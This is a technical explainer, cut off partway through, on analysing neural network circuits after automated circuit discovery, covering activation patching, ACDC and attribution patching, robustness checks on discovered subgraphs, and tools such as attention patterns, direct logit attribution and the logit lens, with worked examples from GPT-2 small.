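# Manual Analysis After Automated Circuit Discovery

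## What circuit discovery returns and what it leaves unexplained

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its answers, in enough detail that a person could write the computation down as an algorithm. They usually study one behaviour at a time and look for its circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation that they claim carries out the behaviour. This search is called circuit discovery. Researchers found the first circuits in language models slowly, by hand. Since 2023, algorithms have done much of the searching. They return a list of parts and connections, which shows where in the network the behaviour is carried out. The list doesn't show what each part computes, and people have mostly had to work that out themselves.

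### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Much of the field's evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It splits the year 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 whole, so researchers need to choose example sentences carefully.

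At each token's position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and every later part of the model reads from it and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Outputs stay in the stream unless a later layer deletes them, so every part has a direct connection to every later one. For example, a part in layer 2 can pass information straight to a part in layer 9.

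Attention heads move information between positions. A head has a query-key part, which decides where the head reads, and an output-value part, which decides what it writes. The query-key part compares the current position with the earlier ones and produces the attention pattern, the weights with which the head reads from each of them. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$, the head adds

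$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the output-value part; the query and key matrices enter only through $A$. Heads in the same layer work independently and their outputs simply add, which is why a researcher can study one head on its own.

The other main parts are the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. At each position, an MLP layer reads the stream, passes it through a bank of neurons and adds the result back. It has no access to other positions, so a head must first move in any information it needs from earlier in the sentence. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Below, "component" means a head or an MLP layer, unless the analysis uses a finer unit.

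After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers often summarize these scores with the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong answer.

### Patching and ablation

To find out which components matter, researchers mainly use activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another and measures the change in the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple case. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's output with the saved version. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component processes some information about the landmark. They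 repeat this for every component.

The two inputs, a clean and a corrupted prompt, should differ only in the information the researcher wants to trace. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines what the procedure finds. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" in place of the Louvre sentence, for example, it finds where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching misses any component that would respond equally to both prompts. With prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, it finds components that distinguish the two leaders but misses, for instance, one that registers that the answer should be a country.

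The result of patching also depends on its direction. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If the answer needs two components jointly, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, damaging one has no effect because the other covers for it. Real models contain examples of this second case, such as backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task.

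Ablation is similar to patching but less precise. It removes a component's information by replacing its output with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on another input (the last is patching). Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend using values from a corrupted prompt rather than zeros or averages, because this allows more precise experiments and tends to push the model less far from its normal states.

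### The workflow, and the step that algorithms took over

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes, in three steps, a routine that several manual circuit studies had followed. One of its examples, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), illustrates the steps well.

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and a metric. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Their metric was the total probability of two-digit endings above 32, minus the total for 32 and below. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on this probability difference, where 100% is perfect.
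2. Choose the granularity. The units can be whole heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or each head at each token position separately. This choice turns the model into a graph of components and edges.
3. Prune the graph by patching, over and over, until only the parts that the behaviour needs are left. For their corrupted prompts Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally boosts the years after 32 will then boost everything after 01, and the metric falls.

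Researchers repeat this loop with new prompts or a new granularity until they are satisfied with the explanation. In the greater-than study, the pruning itself used path patching, a form of activation patching that affects only chosen routes from one component to another.

Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component it takes the incoming edges one by one, overwrites the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, and checks how much further the pruned model's predictions drift from the full model's. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the drift grows by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge goes for good. This costs a run of the model for every edge it tests, and GPT-2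 small has about 32,000 edges. Attribution patching gets a quick estimate from gradients instead. For an edge with value $e$ and a metric $L$, it approximates the effect of patching as

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

and two forward passes and one backward pass supply this number for all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept the highest-scoring edges and, averaged over three tasks, matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. Oddly, the approximation was not a good one: on the one task where they checked, the scores correlated only weakly with the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

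Newer methods have replaced ACDC, which missed components that work against the right answer, found only one of two inputs when either would suffice, and gave results that varied widely with the choice of metric and threshold. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, value ACDC less for its algorithm than for the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and scored against known circuits. In 2026 the common default is EAP-IG, a variant of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activation. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) recommends it among the thirteen discovery algorithms in its toolkit. Researchers also use learned masks over edges and methods that trace information in a single forward pass, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026)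 describes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) adds attribution graphs, which map the influences behind the answer to a single prompt.

Automated circuit discovery does not interpret the circuits it finds. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) automated the search further by training a reinforcement-learning agent to prune GPT-2 small, starting from 3,000 edges preselected by EAP-IG. One agent trained on twelve behaviours then found circuits for seven others that were not in its training set, which no earlier method had done, to Khadka's knowledge. The agent's circuits were larger than ACDC's on nine of the ten behaviours compared. Khadka states that the work automates "the search alone" and leaves open what each component computes.

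ACDC works by pruning, and Conmy and colleagues note that it considers only a narrow class of hypotheses, about whether a path through the model matters. It cannot accept or reject a claim like "this head copies the start year."

### What the greater-than subgraph looks like

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges when Conmy and colleagues scored edges by probability difference instead of KL divergence. Earlier manual work had already found all 68. Conmy and colleagues' encoding of the manually found circuit has 262 edges, but ACDC still recovered all five types of component. The subgraph includes a path through the first MLP layer, then some heads in the middle layers, then the late MLP layers.

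Each entry in such a list gives a sender and a receiver. For example, one connection in the hand-found circuit runs from head 1 in layer 9 to the MLP in the same layer. When the receiver is a head, the entry also shows whether the edge feeds its queries, keys or values. This is a small clue, because it separates influence on where the head reads from influence on what it writes. Some methods also include an importance score, but the entry contains nothing else.

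The list of edges is also not unique. Khadka ran three methods on the greater-than task, requiring each circuit to come close to the full model's predictions. ACDC kept 84 edges, EAP-IG kept 100 and the reinforcement-learning agent kept 464. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a token-copying task in five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. They got circuits with different edges but found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed anything different. Two different lists can therefore describe the same mechanism, and a researcher can't tell from the edges alone whether they do.

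The list that circuit discovery returns can be faithful, meaning that the circuit alone closely reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Hanna and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit by letting the true start year reach the output only along the circuit's paths and using a start year ending in 01 everywhere else. The model kept 89.5% of its original probability difference. This is good evidence that they found the right region of the model, but a subgraph could pass the same test without anyone knowing what it does.

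### Four questions the edges leave open

After the search, a researcher still has to find out what information each edge carries, what each component does with it, why the components together produce the answer, and on which inputs the explanation holds. Hanna and colleagues tried to answer all four questions for the greater-than task, with mixed success.

The clean and 01 sentences differ only in the start year, so if corrupting an edge hurts the answer, the edge must carry something that depends on that year. That could be the exact year or just roughly how early or late in the century it falls. Hanna and colleagues had to inspect the heads to find out. The heads read from the position of the start year, and their outputs boosted that year above every other token in the vocabulary, which suggests that the edges carry the exact year. How the year is represented remained unclear. Internal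 representations ran in year order along two dimensions, but removing those dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. When the researchers erased all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

Components that look alike in the graph can do different jobs. The greater-than circuit contains the MLP layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0). Layers 9 and 10 boost the years after the start year. Layer 11 seems to boost only about the first fifty of them, perhaps reflecting a limit on how long wars last. Layer 8 shows no such pattern and works mainly by feeding the other three. Cutting its direct route to the output reduced performance by 14%, while cutting its indirect routes reduced it by 39%. A single component can also do different jobs at different token positions, as head 4 of layer 1 does in a hand-found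 circuit for completing Python docstrings. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could infer this from ACDC's output at any granularity they tried, because they had not split the graph by position.

Hanna and colleagues made the least progress on why the parts together produce "greater than", and they say that they have no conclusive answer. They examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP layer 10. Most made almost no difference, and no single neuron computed greater-than, but the summed output of the ten most important ones gave a rough version of it. This shows how the computation is spread across neurons, but the layers could be doing something like a general comparison of numbers or looking up memorised facts about which years come after which, because the same edges fit both explanations.

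Patching gives evidence only about the kind of prompts the researcher used, and this limit is the easiest to overlook. Hanna and colleagues tested their circuit on other kinds. With everything outside the circuit ablated, GPT-2 kept 98.8% of its performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" (YY stands for the last two digits of the start year), and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it kept 67.8%, and needed another MLP layer and two more heads to reach 90.3%. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have completed correctly, GPT-2 used other components and repeated YY. When the sentence gave the end year first and left the start year to be completed, GPT-2 used the same circuit and predicted a later year, although only an earlier one makes sense.

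## Checking the subgraph before interpreting it

Some components appear in a discovered subgraph only because of how the researcher ran the search, and others are missing for the same reason. A few fairly easy checks catch many of these errors before anyone spends time interpreting a head. The prompts and the patching direction are worth checking first because they limit what the search can find. If either is wrong, tuning the threshold won't help much.

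### Change the contrast

In the greater-than study, the corrupted prompts had a start year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita (2024) questioned that choice in *Information Flow Routes*. Their method runs the model once without patching, traces back from the output, and at each step keeps only the inputs that contribute a large enough share of the result. They count a head as active on a prompt if the method keeps at least one of its connections.

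On GPT-2 small, the heads that mattered for the original sentences mattered about as much for the 01 sentences. This is expected, because 00 is not a valid ending after 01 and the model still has to compare years. When Ferrando and Voita used 00 instead, the greater-than heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that a person chose.

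Their evidence for this is indirect, because they measured which heads were active but did not rerun the patching. If a head is active on both prompts but writes a different year on each, patching would still detect it. An 01 contrast is more likely to hide a component that does the same thing for every start year, such as one that registers that the sentence needs a later year. The 00 contrast is also flawed, because GPT-2 keeps 1700 as one token, so the swap changes the tokenization as well as the year.

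Heimersheim and Nanda list the options for another much-studied task, indirect object identification (IOI). The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the right answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, the first name | The answer's name and its position |
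| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, still the second name | The answer's name but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All the relevant components |

If a component appears under one contrast but not another, the difference may just be a clue to what the component responds to. A component that disappears when the researcher only rewords the prompts is more worrying. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which circuits found with EAP-IG changed markedly under paraphrase. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations while searching and a wide range of prompts when confirming the result.

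### Patch in both directions

Noising means patching corrupted activations into the clean run, and denoising means patching clean activations into the corrupted run. A toy case shows how the two can give different results for the same head.

Suppose heads A and B both feed a component C, and only C affects the output. Each head has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A alone, in either direction, leaves one head at 1 and the other at 0. The direction only changes which run the researcher compares this mixed state with.

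| How C combines A and B | C in the clean run | C in the corrupted run | C after noising one head | C after denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0: answer destroyed | 0: no change |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1: no change | 1: answer restored |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1: half lost | 1: half restored |

Denoising one head at a time therefore misses both heads in an AND combination, and noising one head at a time misses both in an OR combination. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to sort edges by running discovery in both directions. Edges that appear only under noising belong to AND combinations, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR combinations, and those that appear in both are additive. Both runs have to prune about equally hard, or some additive edges will look like AND or OR edges.

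Most discovery methods use only noising. Conmy and colleagues tested three of them on a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads, with outputs $x$ and $y$, feed an OR gate:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the other was still enough, and then had to keep the second. A gradient-based method found neither. When both heads output 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat, so the gradient is zero for both.

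Faithfulness does not reveal this error, since a circuit with one branch of an OR can reproduce the behaviour perfectly well. A better test is to corrupt the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call the resulting score "kill":

$$\text{Kill} = \frac{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{circuit corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{all corrupted}}}$$

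Here $Y$ is the average logit difference, and "all" means every component the search considered. If a circuit is faithful but its kill score is well below 1, the model probably has another route to the answer. A high score can also be misleading, because corrupting general-purpose heads damages almost any task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore corrupt the same circuit on other tasks, such as addition and subject-verb agreement, and subtract the average damage on those tasks.

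Interactions like these can reverse a ranking. In the IOI circuit, backup heads initially scored 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held components further downstream at their clean values so that those components could not compensate, and the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

Denoising has another weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer maps the combination to "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, while noising finds both. If denoising picks out a single late component, the researcher should look for what feeds it before concluding that it performs the task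 alone.

### Separate the token positions

Many automatic methods give each edge one score, summed over all token positions. This can merge different steps of a computation into one, as with the docstring head that does two jobs at different positions. It can also misrank edges. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, the two scores cancel, and the method may drop the edge. An edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

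Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used the IOI task in GPT-2 small to measure two problems with combining edge scores across positions: positive and negative scores can cancel, and small effects can add up. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges once with cancellation allowed and once using absolute values. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they kept the scoring the same and changed only the sample of prompts. For small effects adding up, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

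Their alternative is a version of attribution patching that scores each edge at each position. Most edges stay within one position, but attention connects different positions. When a head at one position reads from an earlier one, the method replaces the query, key or value with its corrupted version, recalculates what the head would write, and estimates the effect on the answer as usual.

This works easily when all the prompts have the same length. When lengths differ, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, propose and apply the spans. The choice of spans matters. On greater-than sentences, Claude first put all four digits of the start year in one span. When the researchers also told it which tokens most influenced GPT-2's answer, it separated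 the first two digits from the last two, as a human had done.

On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction is expected, because an ordinary circuit includes each of its edges at every position. The position-aware method requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out many natural datasets.

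A researcher can check an existing subgraph by scoring its main heads separately at each position. If a head's scores have opposite signs, or are large at two unrelated positions, the head probably needs two explanations.

### Try a network that cannot do the task

A search over thousands of edges may find a subgraph that fits the data even if the model has no mechanism for the task. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with what they call reset networks. They took a trained model and shuffled the parts of its query, key and value matrices within each layer. This disrupts what the model had learned but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations.

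The task was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model sees "A" again, it should predict "B". The small model had two layers of attention heads and 305 edges. Conmy and colleagues ran three discovery methods on both the trained and the shuffled version, and measured how closely each subgraph matched the *trained* model's predictions. No method should have made much progress on the shuffled version.

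All three methods did clearly better on the trained model, so they were detecting something real. But two of them, HISP (which ranks components by a gradient-based score) and subnetwork probing (which learns a mask over components), also improved the match on the shuffled model when they replaced the removed activations with zeros. Subnetwork probing also did so to some extent with activations from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

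A researcher can repeat the control by running the chosen method with the same settings on a shuffled copy of the model, then plotting the match against the number of edges for both models. If the two curves look alike, the subgraph from the trained model is poor evidence of a mechanism. If they differ, the result is reassuring about the method but does not show that every edge in the subgraph belongs there.

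### Vary the threshold and the metric

Every method has a setting that controls how much it prunes, and there is rarely a principled way to choose it. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC several times on a four-layer model that fills in argument names in Python docstrings. With a KL-divergence threshold of 0.095, the subgraph had 34 edges and included five heads that researchers had already identified by hand. It lacked a sixth head that those researchers considered helpful but not essential. That head appeared when the threshold was lowered to 0.005, which gave a subgraph of 258 edges, and also in a 98-edge subgraph that ACDC found using logit difference instead of KL divergence. It makes sense to interpret the five heads first and the sixth later.

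A subgraph can contain the right heads and still do the task badly. On its own, the 34-edge subgraph had an average logit difference of −1.7, so it favoured the wrong argument name, while the full model scored 0.48. A 37-edge circuit based on the earlier manual work did about as badly, at −1.6. Both seem to contain the main heads but too few of the connections those heads need.

Lower thresholds also bring in components that are hard to judge. On the IOI task, ACDC at a threshold of 0.0575 returned nine heads, all of them in the circuit researchers had found by hand. At about 0.004 it returned 443 edges. This larger subgraph included heads known to work against the right answer, which the stricter run had missed, and many heads the earlier study had not documented. The undocumented heads could be real discoveries or noise, and the threshold alone isn't enough to determine which.

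Changing the metric can matter even more. The 68-edge greater-than subgraph, which contained no false edges, came from one run, at a single threshold, with probability difference as the metric. Conmy and colleagues also scored ACDC across the whole range of thresholds, using the area under a curve that compares correct edges with false ones. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with probability difference, so a method that does well in one run can still be very unstable.

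Each metric can mislead in a different way. Logit difference can rise because a patch damages the model generally and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately. Probability exaggerates effects near a tipping point, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy misses any component that does not change the top answer by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics for every experiment, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

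### When a check fails

If the search could not have found part of the circuit, the researcher should rerun it with a different contrast, in the other direction, or with positions separated. This is often quick. One ACDC run on the IOI task took eight minutes on a single GPU, although some larger runs took hours. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues makes switching methods easier, because it turns a user's own dataset into a discovery task and gives its algorithms a common interface.

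If the components change with the type of prompt, what looks like one behaviour may be several, and it is better to study one of them. When looking for the source of gender bias in Llama-3-8B, Haklay and colleagues used only one type of anti-stereotypical sentence from their dataset, and only the examples in which bias led the model to the wrong profession. The resulting explanation covers less, but it is more likely to describe a single mechanism.

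If a method does as well on a shuffled network, or if hardly any component survives a reasonable change of settings, there is nothing stable to interpret and the right decision is to stop. There is no agreed cutoff for how much has to survive, but requiring identical edges would be too strict. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on toy models, small enough to list every candidate explanation, in which several different circuits and interpretations all met the field's current criteria. A researcher can therefore go ahead when the same main components keep appearing, even if the smaller edges around them change.

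## Reading what each component attends to and writes

Once researchers have a stable list of components, they usually start by looking at what each one does in an ordinary run of the model. The tools for this record activations or multiply out weights without changing the model. This makes them quick, but it also means they can suggest what a head or layer does and can't show that the model's answer depends on it.

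### Attention patterns

At position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and at every position $j$ up to $i$ it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. If these vectors have $d$ dimensions, the weights are

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the softmax makes the weights positive and makes each row add up to 1. Most tools draw $A$ as a square grid. A row is a destination, the position that receives information, and a column is a source. Everything above the diagonal is empty because the model can't read ahead.

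The tutorial *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which the model should continue with "Hart". Three common head types are easy to picture on this prompt and even easier to spot on a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, where each type produces a diagonal stripe in its attention pattern.

| Head type | Where it attends | In the "Alex Hart" prompt | On the repeated random tokens |
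|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The token just before | From "Hart" to the first "Alex" | Stripe 1 position back |
| Duplicate token | The earlier copy of the current token | From the second "Alex" to the first | Stripe 100 positions back |
| Induction | The token after the earlier copy | From the second "Alex" to "Hart" | Stripe 99 positions back |

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found the IOI circuit by hand, ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens. The two heads with the highest average attention to the previous token were the two it had already labelled previous-token heads on the IOI sentences. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so this is good evidence that the two heads respond to position itself. But this kind of test doesn't show what a head contributes to a particular circuit. For example, induction heads normally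 help to copy a token to the output, but in the IOI circuit they pass later heads the position where the repeated name first occurred.

Many grids also have a bright first column. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads attended to a start marker and did nothing when there was no earlier copy. They recommend multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at the source, $A_{ij}\,\lVert W_V x_j \rVert$, which shows how large a vector the head moves from there. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a name has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The products are 0.09 and 0.5, so the head moves a larger vector from the name. The researcher can ignore the first column if it fades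 after this correction, but if it stays bright, the head is moving something from the first position.

Even a corrected attention pattern shows only which positions a head reads from. Each position may also hold information about other tokens that earlier heads wrote there. In the tutorial's patching experiments on GPT-2 small, information about the first name "Alex" moves to the position of "Hart" around layer 4. A later head that attends to "Hart" could therefore be reading information about either name.

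An attention pattern also doesn't show what the head writes. Wang and colleagues found two groups of heads that attend to names in the same way, but one group raises the logit of the name it attends to and the other lowers it. A large attention weight doesn't show that the answer depends on the head either, since later components may not use what the head moved.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how far a component's output points towards the right answer. The model scores each token $t$ by taking the dot product of the residual stream at the last position with the token's unembedding vector $u_t$. Since the stream is a sum of outputs, a component that wrote $o$ contributes

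$$\mathrm{DLA} = o \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

to the logit difference. The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the stream just before scoring. Wang and colleagues also left it out, because the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results.

In a small example with invented numbers, the residual stream has three dimensions, $u_{\text{Mary}} = (2, 0, 1)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (0, 1, 1)$. The difference $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ is $(2, -1, 0)$.

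| Head | Output | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5, 3) | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | (0, 0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Head A favours Mary and head B favours John. Head C has the largest output, or close to it, but scores zero because it raises both names equally. It might be the head that makes the model predict a name at all, and a researcher who looked only at this score would miss it.

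DLA measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so it can underestimate components that work mainly by feeding later layers, like MLP layer 8 in the greater-than circuit. The scores are most useful alongside an intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied DLA to heads in a model that places digits on a Sudoku-like grid. One kind of head lowered a digit's score across a column that already contained it, and raised the score if the digit was absent. The study also replaced heads' outputs with their averages. For a head assigned to columns 4 to 6, the resulting suppression gap was 1.43 logits in the target region, compared with −0.17 in a control.

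### When later heads erase the output

A high DLA score can also be misleading, because the method assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints that some components clear space by reading an earlier output and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model.

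They measured how much of a head's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio in the residual stream was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the early head's output. To check that these heads were reacting to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the heads' value inputs. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

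Suppose that a later head D in the invented example writes −0.9 times the output of head A. DLA gives A a score of 2.5 and D a score of −2.25, for a net contribution of 0.25. D is only removing most of A's output, but a researcher might read the two scores as separate evidence for and against Mary.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts for which DLA would wrongly credit the early head. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors happened to line up with the head's usual output, and for each they wrote a prompt that made the token the natural next word. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". DLA credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, for 300 random samples, its DLA score hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the cupboard sentence to favour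 "bottom". When they did the same to four other heads with high scores on each prompt, those scores changed a lot.

This counterexample comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it does show that we can't assume an output that points towards the answer helps cause it. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that constant contributions cancel out, and combining DLA with activation patching.

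### The logit lens

DLA looks at one component's output. The logit lens applies the same scoring step to the whole residual stream partway through the model:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using grids that show the top guess for each token (column) at each layer (row). In GPT-2, the guesses often became sensible by the middle layers. After "GPT-3, an", the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". But in a prompt that plainly repeated the word "plasma", the right answer appeared only in the last few layers.

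The lens works less well on some models than others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some words too much probability and others too little, and its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Their replacement, the tuned lens, first passes $h_\ell$ through a learned linear map and offset for that layer. They train the map and offset so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions.

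The choice of lens can change what a researcher sees. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst". The logit lens showed nothing readable before layer 9, while the tuned lens showed the process from layer 3, including an MLP unit in layer 5 that decoded to "opposite". A layer that seems unreadable may therefore hold information in a format that the lens can't decode.

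An answer can also be readable without the model using it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested this on questions like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", using the logit lens and a variant, the Jacobian lens, which takes into account how later layers usually transform a vector. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the intermediate answer ("Texas") was readable both at the city's position and at the position where the model answers. The researchers then edited the stream by swapping the direction for one state or country for that of another. At the city's position, this could redirect the final answer 92–98% of the time. At the answer position, the edits showed that the model wasn't using the intermediate answer. A researcher with only the lens would probably have picked the answer position, because "Texas" appears there just before "Austin".

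The same study has an example of the opposite error, where the Jacobian lens missed information that the model used. On prompts asking for antonyms, the lens ranked the given word only about 200th at the word's own position in layer 4. But copying in the residual stream from a prompt with a different word made the model produce the new word's antonym in 80% of cases.

Later layers can also fail to use readable information, or suppress it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 problems that required it to recall two numbers and add them. On some wrong answers, the lens showed both numbers but not their sum. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the lens on letter-counting tasks to find where the model suppresses a correct answer. These results suggest where a computation fails, but confirming this requires an intervention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability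 Agents* (2026) therefore gives its language-model agents a patching tool as well as a logit lens.

### The output-value matrix

Attention patterns and DLA depend on the prompts. A researcher can also work out from the weights what a head would write if it put all its attention on one position:

$$\text{logit added to } t = u_t \cdot (W_O W_V\, x_j)$$

For a head in the first layer, $x_j$ is roughly the token's embedding, so the researcher can calculate this for every pair of tokens. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion values, and in practice people look at the largest ones. For later heads, the embedding is a poor approximation of what the head reads. Wang and colleagues instead used the residual stream after the first MLP layer to calculate a copy score for the heads that move names to the output.

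The formula also explains some odd errors. The token at the destination affects how strongly a head attends to "keep", but not what the head writes. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in one-layer models.

To find heads that copy, they summarized each matrix by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it reads.

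This tool shows what a head could write, but the head may never write it on the task, because it may not attend to the token in question. If the head's output mainly feeds into other heads, the list of promoted words may also look like noise. For example, Wang and colleagues think duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit pass on a position, which corresponds to no word in the vocabulary.

### Neurons and features

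MLP layers have no attention pattern to inspect, so the usual first step is to run the model on a large collection of text, record how strongly one neuron responds to each token, and read the passages with the highest values. If they are all about prices, a reasonable first guess is that the neuron responds to prices.

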